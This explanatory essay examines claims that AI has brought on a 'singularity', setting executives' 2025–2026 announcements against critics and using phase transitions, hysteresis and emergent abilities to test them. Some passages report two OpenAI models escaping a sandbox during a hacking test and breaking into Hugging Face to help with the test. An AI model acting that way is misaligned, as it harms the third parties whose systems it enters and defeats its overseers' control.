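# Claims that human and machine thinking have crossed an irreversible threshold, and how to test them

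## What do people mean when they say a threshold has been crossed?

People who claim that artificial intelligence (AI) has carried civilisation past a point of no return usually call that point the singularity. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. In writing on AI, the word means a supposed break in history caused by machine intelligence.

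In 2025 and 2026 the heads of several large AI companies announced that an irreversible change in human and machine thinking had begun or was close, and a number of researchers replied that it had not begun. The two sides often meant different things: machines that design better machines, a future that nobody can forecast, a union of human and machine minds, or a dependence on machines that people can no longer give up. Each of these is a claim about a threshold, which is a value of some cause beyond which a system behaves differently.

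### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to develop the electronic computer and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for other mathematicians. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote, in a single sentence, that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam did not say who had chosen the word, and he did not mention intelligent machines or a date.

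Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

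Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, put Ulam's word and Good's mechanism together. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he gives a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Later writers mostly quote a talk he gave ten years afterwards at a symposium with NASA sponsorship. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to an intelligence greater than the human one:

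- a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- a large network that wakes up together with its users
- a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman
- a biological improvement of the brain

Whichever came first, Vinge expected the new minds to create still better ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to the earlier step from animals to humans. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, but people can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such tests much faster still. He called the result "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of this change, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

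Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist and futurist, popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He hopes that people will merge with machines rather than be left behind by them, as Vinge feared. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans and computers essentially to merge around 2045. They would merge through brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals directly between nerve cells and a computer. Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, quotes Kurzweil's expectation that in the 2030s these interfaces will "connect the top layers of our neocortex to the cloud" (the neocortex is the outer part of the brain) and expand human intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045.

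### The announcements of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began his blog post of 10 June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity*, with the words, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing, not even light, can return. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) explains "takeoff" as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and places Altman among those who expect a fairly slow takeoff.

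The rest of *The Gentle Singularity* is milder than its first line. Altman described scientists using AI to do AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and granted that it differs from a system that rewrites its own code with no people involved. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, with each improvement speeding up the next. Altman also expected that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

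Several executives used similar language in the first half of 2026, on dates given in Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. On 23 March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he believed artificial general intelligence (AGI) had in effect already arrived. AGI means a system that matches people across every kind of mental work, and writers usually treat it as a possible step towards a singularity, not as the singularity itself. Huang also seems to distinguish the two, since he has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* On 20 May Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and described the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal for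 the singularity.

On 22 July Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity". Marcus points out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk had said much the same in January and, in some form, as far back as 2017. In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released three days after Musk's post, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added, "This is the moment." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he also said that he and his colleagues used to talk about that moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he now expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

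Both remarks came soon after an incident at OpenAI. During a test of hacking skill, two of the company's models escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them with the test.

On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, lectured to economists and bankers at the meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. Clark (2026) published the text in *Import AI 477*. It contains the sentence "The singularity is here". He said that convincing evidence had arrived that year, citing AI's role in solving long-standing mathematical problems, designing viruses and drugs, and operating laboratory equipment. He thought the most important consequence was that science as a whole would speed up. In his introduction to the text, he referred to "the early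 stages of the singularity".

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This nineteenth-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Elon Musk responded two days later. The headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) gives his words as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He named no model and offered no specific evidence.

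On the same day, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, warned that "Superintelligence is arriving". He feared that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint, and he rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* noted that Alpöge's claim was still unverified.

### The replies

Journalists asked people who had written on the subject for years about Altman's July remark, and most of them disagreed with it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that he did not believe the threshold had been met and did not think Altman believed it either. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, a forecast that is hard to reconcile with the claim that the threshold has already been crossed. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said,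 "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared the crossing to a fall into a black hole, saw only "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because present systems do not keep learning once they are in use. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, said that AI systems "do not want anything" and take their purposes from the people who set their objectives.

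James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, was the exception. Shivam reports that Barrat agreed with Altman and cited the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that AI had already "slipped from our control".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, complained that none of the executives had defined the singularity, and he tried several definitions himself. If it means technology beyond human control, he argued, people can still switch the technology off and mostly choose not to, out of greed. If it means merging with machines through brain implants, that has plainly not happened. He also did not think that the future had become impossible to foresee. He thought Good's machine, which would be better than any person at everything, was a long way off. By his count, AI could do no more than two of the ten tasks he had drawn up for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.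 He doubted that later generations would ever call a single moment the singularity, and he thought Hassabis's "foothills" was the safer word.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney objected to the comparison behind most of these statements. They argue that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale, so it makes little sense to ask which is higher. *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), a news page from the same university, adds a simpler reason for answering no: AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks used in current AI, replied to Musk's November post with a joke about superintelligence that has not produced a fully self-driving car, and added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

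### Four claims with one name

News outlets explained Altman's July remark differently. ABC News took him to mean that the technology can now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in *Fortune*, described the singularity as AI that surpasses humans. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* described it as the threshold beyond which people cannot predict the technology's advance. Any of these could happen without the others. A society could also depend completely on machines, as a city depends on its water pumps, even if those machines never improve.

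Good claims that machines come to improve themselves without people. For this to be true, the share of the work of building a new AI system that people neither direct nor check would have to rise to nearly 100%, and each improvement would have to take less time than the one before. Altman's "larval" stage does not meet the first condition, by his own description. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that improvement of AI mainly by AI is "slowly arriving", but he thought it nothing new in kind, because people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint.

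People who make this first claim, including Wang, often also talk about losing control, which is a separate question about whether people can still stop a running system. Barrat and Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, interpreted the Hugging Face incident very differently. Barrat saw people losing control. Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would also set its own goals and sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

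For Vinge, crossing the threshold makes the future itself unpredictable. The relevant measure is how many years ahead extending known trends still predicts better than guessing. As a rough gauge, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers could once set their most fantastic futures millions of years away, but by 1993 they felt "an opaque wall across the future" that stood much closer. Clark quoted Vinge's sentence about discarded models to his audience at the IMF, but then made a forecast. He said that for half a century research productivity had fallen in most countries while the number of researchers grew, and that AI would now reverse this. His version of the claim depends on the amount of discovery per researcher, which is easier to measure.

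Kurzweil's merger has a strict form and a loose one. In the strict form, a device links the brain to a computer, and the quantities to watch are the number of people who have such a device and the rate at which information crosses it without passing through eyes, ears or hands. In a 2025 post, Altman imagined that true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might arrive in about a decade, and that some people would then decide to "plug in". The loose form requires no surgery. A person and a machine count as one thinker when they work closely enough together, and the quantity to watch is the share of the person's reasoning that takes place in the machine. Altman's remark in the same post that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly" fits this form better. Vinge had called this path "Intelligence Amplification". In 1993 he thought that a person with a doctorate and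 a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Kurzweil now uses the loose form. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he says that people have already put language and purpose into a machine, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". The same feature quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who worries about the strict form. After enough changes to a brain, she writes, "the person who remains may not even be you". Counting implants would not settle her worry, which is about personal identity.

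A final claim is that people can no longer do without machines. Altman wrote that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day for increasingly important tasks, but heavy use does not necessarily mean they depend on it. Crossing this threshold would change how much worse people and institutions perform when they lose the machines, and how long they take to return to their old level. If recovery takes very long, the change is irreversible in a practical sense, meaning that it is possible to undo but too slow or too costly to undo over a stated period.

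Less prominent writers also make the last two claims, often together. *Rationality Under AI Mediation*, an essay submitted to the discussion forum LessWrong, opens with someone whose job application was rejected and who cannot find out why. The essay argues that software now stands between people and the world, filtering applications before an employer reads them and ranking the news before a reader judges it, and that this reshapes human thinking from outside. It calls this an "epistemic singularity" (epistemic means related to knowledge) and says it is already happening, while superintelligence is still to come.

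People lose the ability to predict the decisions that govern their lives while institutions get better at predicting people. The essay's example is a loan. A model predicts that somebody will default, the bank refuses credit, the applicant never builds a credit history, and the model's next prediction is more confident. People also can't simply leave, because opting out increasingly brings "degraded access, higher friction, and social exclusion". One would test this version by measuring how many important decisions reach a person only after software has filtered the options, and what people lose by opting out.

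The essay also carries an automated notice from the forum LessWrong, rejecting it under a rule against work that a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) wrote or substantially helped to write. The notice does not prove that a chatbot wrote any of the essay.

### Three kinds of growth

People who announce a singularity nearly always appeal to the speed of progress, and they often call that progress exponential whether or not it is. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as when a saver puts 100 coins in a box each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period. If the coins in the box doubled each year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years and about a million times as many after twenty, but the number would still be finite on any date.

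Growth can also be faster than exponential, which means that the doubling time gets shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take two years in total, so the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. This is a finite-time singularity, and it is the closest the AI debate comes to the mathematical meaning of "singularity".

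The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let x be the quantity that grows and t the time, with c and k as positive constants:

- linear: dx/dt = c, so x rises at a steady rate
- exponential: dx/dt = kx, so the rate of growth is proportional to what is already there
- faster than exponential, in the example above: dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t) from a starting value x₀, and the denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(kx₀)

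No real quantity becomes infinite, so if growth follows a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, it must depart from that curve before then. Shrinking doubling times do not always lead to such a date. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. The quantity then grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

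Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but he and Good described a process in which each generation of machines produces the next one sooner, which is faster than exponential growth if the steps stay equally large. Altman described ordinary exponential growth, writing of "the long arc of exponential technological progress" and of a single smooth curve that looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" from any point on it. He thought this explained why living through the singularity would feel manageable. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, took the same property of the curve as a warning. He told Live Science that feeling we have reached a critical point is poor evidence that we have, because people would feel that way anywhere on an exponential curve.

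## What separates a phase transition from fast growth?

People who say that civilisation has crossed a threshold often compare the change to water freezing or boiling. This comparison implies much more than rapid progress. A quantity can grow a millionfold while the system behind it keeps working in the same way, whereas water turns from liquid to gas within a fraction of a degree. Physicists and mathematicians have exact terms for that kind of change, and these terms show what evidence anyone claiming one would need.

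### Phase transitions in physics

A phase transition is a change in a system's overall state that happens when some cause reaches a critical value. Physicists call this cause the control parameter, and they track the change of state with a quantity called the order parameter. When water boils, temperature is the control parameter and density can serve as the order parameter. Heating water from 20 °C to 99 °C lowers its density by about 4%. At sea level it boils at 100 °C, and the steam is about 1,600 times less dense than the liquid.

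Boiling is a first-order transition because the density jumps. In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump, although the growth starts abruptly. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) illustrates both with a magnet. Each atom behaves like a tiny magnet, or spin, and in a simple model it can point one of two ways. In a hot magnet, the spins point at random and cancel out. Below a critical temperature (770 °C for iron), they begin to line up, and the overall magnetization rises continuously from zero as the magnet cools. If someone then keeps the magnet cold and slowly reverses a weak magnetic field around it, the magnetization switches direction in a single jump. The same magnet can therefore show either kind of transition, depending on whether one varies the temperature or the field.

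Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system can have a phase transition. Kadanoff derives this from the Ising model, a grid of spins in which each spin pushes its neighbours to point the same way. Let c stand for one arrangement of the whole grid, H(c) for its energy, and T for the temperature in units of energy. The probability of c is proportional to e^(−H(c)/T), and the grid's average properties follow from the sum of these terms over all arrangements:

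Z = Σ e^(−H(c)/T)

Ten spins have 1,024 arrangements, so Z has 1,024 terms. Each term changes smoothly with the temperature and the field, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. The magnetization follows from the logarithm of Z, which is also smooth because Z is always positive. Only a sum of infinitely many terms can have a break. Physicists took some time to accept this. At a meeting in 1937, the audience could not agree whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

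Real magnets are finite, but they still seem to switch at a point because the change gets steeper as the system gets larger, and even an iron nail contains more than 10²² atoms. In suitable units, a single spin in a field h has an average magnetization of tanh h, which climbs smoothly from −1 to 1 and reaches 0.76 at h = 1. If 1,000 spins always moved together, as they nearly do in a small cold magnet, a field of 0.001 would produce the same average magnetization.

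Philosophers of physics disagree about how seriously to take the assumption of an infinitely large system. *Less is Different* (2011) defends it as the source of the mathematics that describes phase transitions so well, but grants that the argument for needing it is not a rigorous theorem. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) points out a contradiction: real systems are finite and have phase transitions, phase transitions need a mathematical break, and finite systems have no such breaks. One way to resolve it is to describe transitions without requiring a break.

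We shouldn't expect a society to change at a perfectly sharp point, because eight billion people are far fewer than the atoms in a nail, and people differ from one another. A less sharp change could still be a phase transition if larger groups changed more steeply than smaller ones.

### Bifurcations and hysteresis

Sudden change does not require a huge number of parts. A single equation can produce it:

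dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and r is the control parameter, a push from outside. The term x is a feedback that makes the state rise faster the higher it already is. The term −x³ opposes this feedback and outweighs it when x is large.

The system rests where dx/dt = 0, which means r = x³ − x. For any r between about −0.385 and 0.385 (exactly ±2/(3√3)), it has three rest states. The outer two are stable, so x returns to them after a small disturbance, and the middle one is unstable. Outside that range, there is only one rest state. A bifurcation is a value of r at which rest states appear, vanish or change their stability.

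Suppose somebody raises r slowly from −1 to 1, lets x settle at every step, and then lowers r again:

| r | x on the way up | x on the way down |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

When r passes about 0.385, the lower rest state vanishes and x rises from −0.58 to about 1.15. Lowering r back to 0.3 does not restore the old state, because the upper state still exists there. The system falls back only when r drops below about −0.385. This property, where undoing the cause by the same amount does not undo the effect, is called hysteresis. Hysteresis alone does not make a change irreversible, since lowering r below −0.385 restores the old state. Whether the change is irreversible in practice depends on how hard it is to lower r that far.

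*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gives two physical examples. Water can stay liquid below 0 °C, but ice melts at exactly 0 °C. In a shallow lake, fertiliser runoff feeds algae, which block the light and kill the plants that held the mud in place. The dead algae then enrich the mud, which releases more nutrients. To clear the lake, people usually have to cut the inflow of nutrients far below the level at which the water turned murky.

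The feedback is essential to the jump. With the sign of one term reversed, the equation becomes dx/dt = r − x − x³, which has exactly one rest state for every r, and x follows r smoothly up and down. But a feedback can also be too weak to produce a jump. Abrams and colleagues measure its strength by the loop gain g, the amount of further change that one unit of change produces after a trip round the loop:

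Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

If g, the gain per round of feedback, is 1.1, a disturbance of 1 grows to about 117 after 50 rounds. If g is 0.5, the disturbance adds 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and the total never exceeds 2. Their figures for Arctic sea ice put g below 1. A warming of 1 °C removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker ocean then absorbs enough sunlight to warm the region by a further 0.3 to 0.5 °C. If we take those figures as g and add up all the rounds, the total warming is 1.4 to 2 °C, so the feedback is important but does not run away by itself.

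Apparent hysteresis is sometimes only delay. In the preprint *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) warn that even a linear system, which has no threshold, can fail to retrace its path if it responds slowly and the cause changes fast. A heavy pot, for example, stays hot for a while after the cook turns down the flame. To tell hysteresis from delay, one has to change the cause slowly or wait for the system to settle.

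Some real thresholds have no hysteresis. In dx/dt = ax − x³, with a as the control parameter, x settles at zero when a is negative and at √a or −√a when a is positive. As a rises past zero, x leaves zero abruptly but without jumping, and it returns along the same path when a falls. The magnet cooling through its critical temperature follows this pattern.

### Exponential growth has no special point

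None of this happens in exponential growth. Altman and Seth both noted that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. Moving forward by one doubling time doubles every value, which is equivalent to relabelling the vertical axis.

A chart of exponential growth seems to have a knee, where the curve turns from flat to steep, but the knee's position depends on the chart's axes. For a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, we can define the knee as the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height. This happens at year 6.7 on a ten-year chart, year 16.7 on a 20-year chart and year 36.7 on a 40-year chart, always 3.3 doublings from the right-hand edge. At year 6.7 on the 20-year chart, the curve is at about a ten-thousandth of the full height, too low to see. If the vertical axis of that chart stops at 1,000 instead of about a million, the knee moves back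 to year 6.6.

On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, an exponential curve becomes a straight line with no knee. A change in the growth rate would still be visible. If a doubling time fell from ten years to one year in 2020, the line would have a corner at 2020, whatever end date the chart used. A curve on its way to a finite-time singularity would bend upwards throughout. So "we have reached the knee of the exponential" is an empty claim, but people can check whether the doubling time has fallen. To show that a corner is a phase transition and not only a change of speed, somebody would also have to identify what caused it and what state the system has entered.

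### Jumps that come from the scoring

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. If a system gets each step right with probability 0.90, and its errors are independent, it completes the task 0.5% of the time (0.90⁵⁰). That rises to 7.7% at 0.95 per step, 36.4% at 0.98, and 60.5% at 0.99. Someone who counts finished tasks would therefore see the system go from useless to fairly good while its accuracy per step rose from 90% to 99%.

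The level of skill at which this jump occurs depends on the length of the task. A system finishes half of its 10-step tasks when it gets 93.3% of steps right, but it needs 98.6% to finish half of its 50-step tasks and 99.86% to finish half of its 500-step tasks.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, makes the point in general terms. Suppose a continuous score Z rises slowly with a model's scale s, for instance Z = a log s + b, and the pass mark is τ. A test that reports only whether Z exceeds τ flips from 0 to 1 as Z passes τ, even though nothing else changes abruptly at that point.

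I would be wrong to call such jumps imaginary, however.

A customer who needs the whole task done gains almost nothing from a system at 0.90 and a great deal from one at 0.99, and a firm might reorganise its work somewhere in between. But this is a jump in the system's usefulness, not evidence that anything inside it has changed in kind.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about this problem since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results (quoted in Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a working definition for tests in which the prompt contains a few solved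 examples, which is that models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it.

Adding three-digit numbers became a standard example of an apparent leap in ability. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The scores seem to leap partly because the models are unevenly spaced, with a first gap of about one doubling in size and a second of nearly four. The scoring also contributes, because a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. As a rough check, suppose that each answer has four digits and that a model gets each digit right independently and with the same probability. The three scores then correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% of digits correct. On that scale, accuracy rises by about 19 points per doubling in the first gap and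 about 11 in the second, so improvement slows as the models grow.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made the general argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps came from the researchers' choice of measure. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves across several families of models. They also allowed that some jumps might be real, and encouraged others to look for them inside the networks.

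In one of several replies, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) deny that the jumps disappear under a better measure. They name tasks where they think the jumps remain, including modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face) and translation from French to English. They also object to the score that Schaeffer's group used to decide what counted as emergent. Four models of increasing size with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score 8.5, the total rise of 85 points divided by a typical step of 10. This is below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump. The objection is fair, but it also applies to claims that an ability is emergent, since any cut-off, like a pass mark, turns a matter of degree into a yes or no.

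Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the mirage argument more directly. They gave models at different stages of training two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they recorded two continuous measures, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures began to improve only when the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, had fallen below a certain value.

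This result is harder to explain away than the addition example because the threshold remained when the measure changed. Du and colleagues describe an improvement that starts at a definite point, which resembles a continuous transition more than a jump. One difficulty is that their horizontal axis shows loss, which is a result of training rather than a cause anyone sets directly, so the finding relates one outcome to another.

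Sheng Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), instead attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language, and a growing skill at using the examples in the prompt. If they are right, many separate "emergent" abilities are one gradual improvement that shows up in many tests.

Krakauer and colleagues think both camps are relying on the wrong evidence. In physics, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a shorter description now predicts its behaviour, as when the laws of fluids predict a flow without tracking single molecules. This can happen gradually, and a sudden gain in ability doesn't show that it has happened, because an ordinary computer program may do nothing useful until somebody adds the last loop. They also doubt that "scale" is a control parameter. Temperature is a single number, whereas a larger language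 model differs from a smaller one in millions of interdependent parameters, in its training text, or in both. They conclude that researchers cannot tell from test scores whether a model has entered a new phase, and have to look at its internal structure.

### Transitions inside networks

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tracked several continuous measures during the training of small versions of the type of network behind current chatbots. These included the length of the words a model produced, its vocabulary, and the statistical distance between probability distributions. The measures changed abruptly and at the same time. One poorly chosen measure could create a false jump, but several unrelated measures are much less likely to create one together.

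*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers that start their training. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models split into a good group and a bad group, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the largest error on any single symbol of the answer. Such a split under otherwise identical conditions is what one would expect from a system with two stable states, like the equation above when r lies between its two limits. An average could hide this kind of jump. If a larger model only had a better chance of landing in the good group, the average score would rise smoothly with size, even though each model had either learnt the method or not.

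Krakauer and colleagues list a few more candidates. In unpublished work on image-recognition networks, Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of the connections changed qualitatively at the model size where test error peaked before falling again. Another study linked a sharp drop in a language model's error to the appearance of an internal representation of grammar. These findings fit the physical idea of a transition better than any benchmark score does, because they show a change inside the network. But they concern particular abilities in particular networks, so a claim about a transition in civilisation would need separate evidence about civilisation. An abrupt change during training is also no evidence of hysteresis, because training runs in one direction. Testing for hysteresis would require reversing the cause and checking whether the new structure stays.

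### The dispute over tipping points

Climate and social scientists have had a similar dispute about the term "tipping point". The term began in social science, where Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling used it to argue that white families in American cities left a neighbourhood rapidly once its share of non-white residents passed a certain level. Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* made the term popular in 2000, and climate scientists adopted it a few years later.

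In *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018) reviewed how scholars had defined "tipping point". They counted 23 distinct features in the definitions and could not sort the definitions clearly by discipline. They worried that such varied use obscured the differences between natural and social systems. Milkoreit's 2023 article on social tipping points has "risks of overuse" in its subtitle.

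Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) made the broadest criticism in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. They observe that people expect a tipping point to be both abrupt and self-sustaining, but the standard climate examples often lack one or both properties. Ice sheet loss sustains itself and cannot be reversed, but it is not abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice was the first tipping point that climate scientists proposed, yet its area shrinks in proportion to the warming and the loss seems reversible.

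Thresholds are hard to locate even in the best-known case, the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water northwards. One review put its threshold between 1.4 and 8 °C of global warming, with low confidence. In some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run but persists in another with identical emissions, and no single temperature separates the two outcomes.

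Kopp and colleagues are still more sceptical about societies. Changes that look abrupt there often build up over decades, and they think only historians looking back can judge whether a change was inevitable or irreversible. Evidence has cast doubt even on the original model of neighbourhoods. They also warn that many people mistake the political target of 1.5 °C for a physical threshold, which encourages fatalism and will damage trust in scientists if nothing dramatic happens on the day the world passes it. They recommend reporting abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification separately. Announcing a singularity on a particular date carries the same risk of a false alarm.

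Abrams and colleagues, including Milkoreit, defend the term by defining it more strictly. They require three properties: a feedback strong enough to sustain itself, a threshold, and persistence, meaning that the system does not return on its own when the cause goes back to its earlier value. They therefore reject some popular examples, such as the spread of smartphones. It had feedbacks, since each new user made the phones more useful to others, and it locked people in, but it lacked a sharp threshold. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023), written earlier by many of the same defenders, allowed tipping points that were neither abrupt nor irreversible, which gave critics some of their strongest arguments.

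Abrams and colleagues answer the complaint that nobody can find the thresholds by arguing that a threshold is rarely one number. The Amazon forest might survive the loss of half its trees in a cool, wet climate but collapse after losing a fifth in a hot, dry one. The threshold is then a surface in several dimensions, and its position along any one dimension depends on the others. The mathematics is sound, and it also answers part of the complaint about "scale" in language models. But someone who claims that a threshold moves has to say how it moves, or no observation could count against the claim.

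Börner and Dijkstra think that both sides confuse crossing a threshold with tipping. A system can cross a threshold and tip much later, or cross it briefly and recover. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, make the same point about how long a climate system stays beyond its threshold. Börner and Dijkstra therefore define tipping by what the system does, without requiring the change to be abrupt or irreversible. Their test uses the simplest linear model, in which the response is proportional to the push and lags behind it. The system has tipped if that model works before the change and persistently fails afterwards, if a recalibrated version works in the new conditions, and if a known feedback explains the difference.

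In their simulations of the AMOC, one linear model described a moderate-emissions scenario quite well. Under high emissions, its error exceeded 5 million cubic metres of water per second, roughly a quarter or more of the current's original strength, and the model never recovered. In a second set of simulations, the test gave correct results only when they allowed the linear model to oscillate over centuries. A poor choice of baseline can therefore lead to a false alarm or a missed change. They leave open how the definition applies to systems that adapt, including societies.

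Catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics closely related to the equation above, is a precedent. In the 1970s it spread from biology to economics, psychology and linguistics. Critics complained that its users rarely justified its assumptions and could predict little with it, and it fell out of favour. The mathematics was sound, but its users lacked evidence that it described their subjects.

### Criteria for a real transition

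Persistence does not belong among the minimum requirements, because a magnet that warms through its critical temperature changes phase and changes back at the same temperature. Whether a change can be undone is a further question. Someone who claims that human or machine thinking has gone through a phase transition should be able to supply:

- **A named cause.** Somebody could in principle raise or lower it while other conditions stay the same. The passing of time does not qualify.
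- **A named state variable.** It has a measurable value, and that value differs before and after the transition.
- **A feedback mechanism.** Near the threshold, each round of change produces at least as much change again.
- **A jump that survives a change of scale.** The jump, or the sudden change of slope, remains when one replaces pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, uses a logarithmic axis, or moves the end date of the chart.

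## What would show that a change cannot be undone?

Some phase transitions are reversible, so anyone who says civilisation has passed a point of no return needs separate evidence that it can't go back. People use "irreversible" in at least four senses, and each requires different evidence.

### Four senses of "irreversible"

A change is irreversible in the strongest sense when the means of reversing it no longer exist. If a species dies out and nobody has stored its cells, for example, there is nothing left to breed it from. To show that a change is irreversible in this sense, someone has to search for surviving copies and for substitutes that could do the same job, and finding even one refutes the claim. Knowledge rarely disappears this completely, because many people and books hold copies of it and people can rediscover it.

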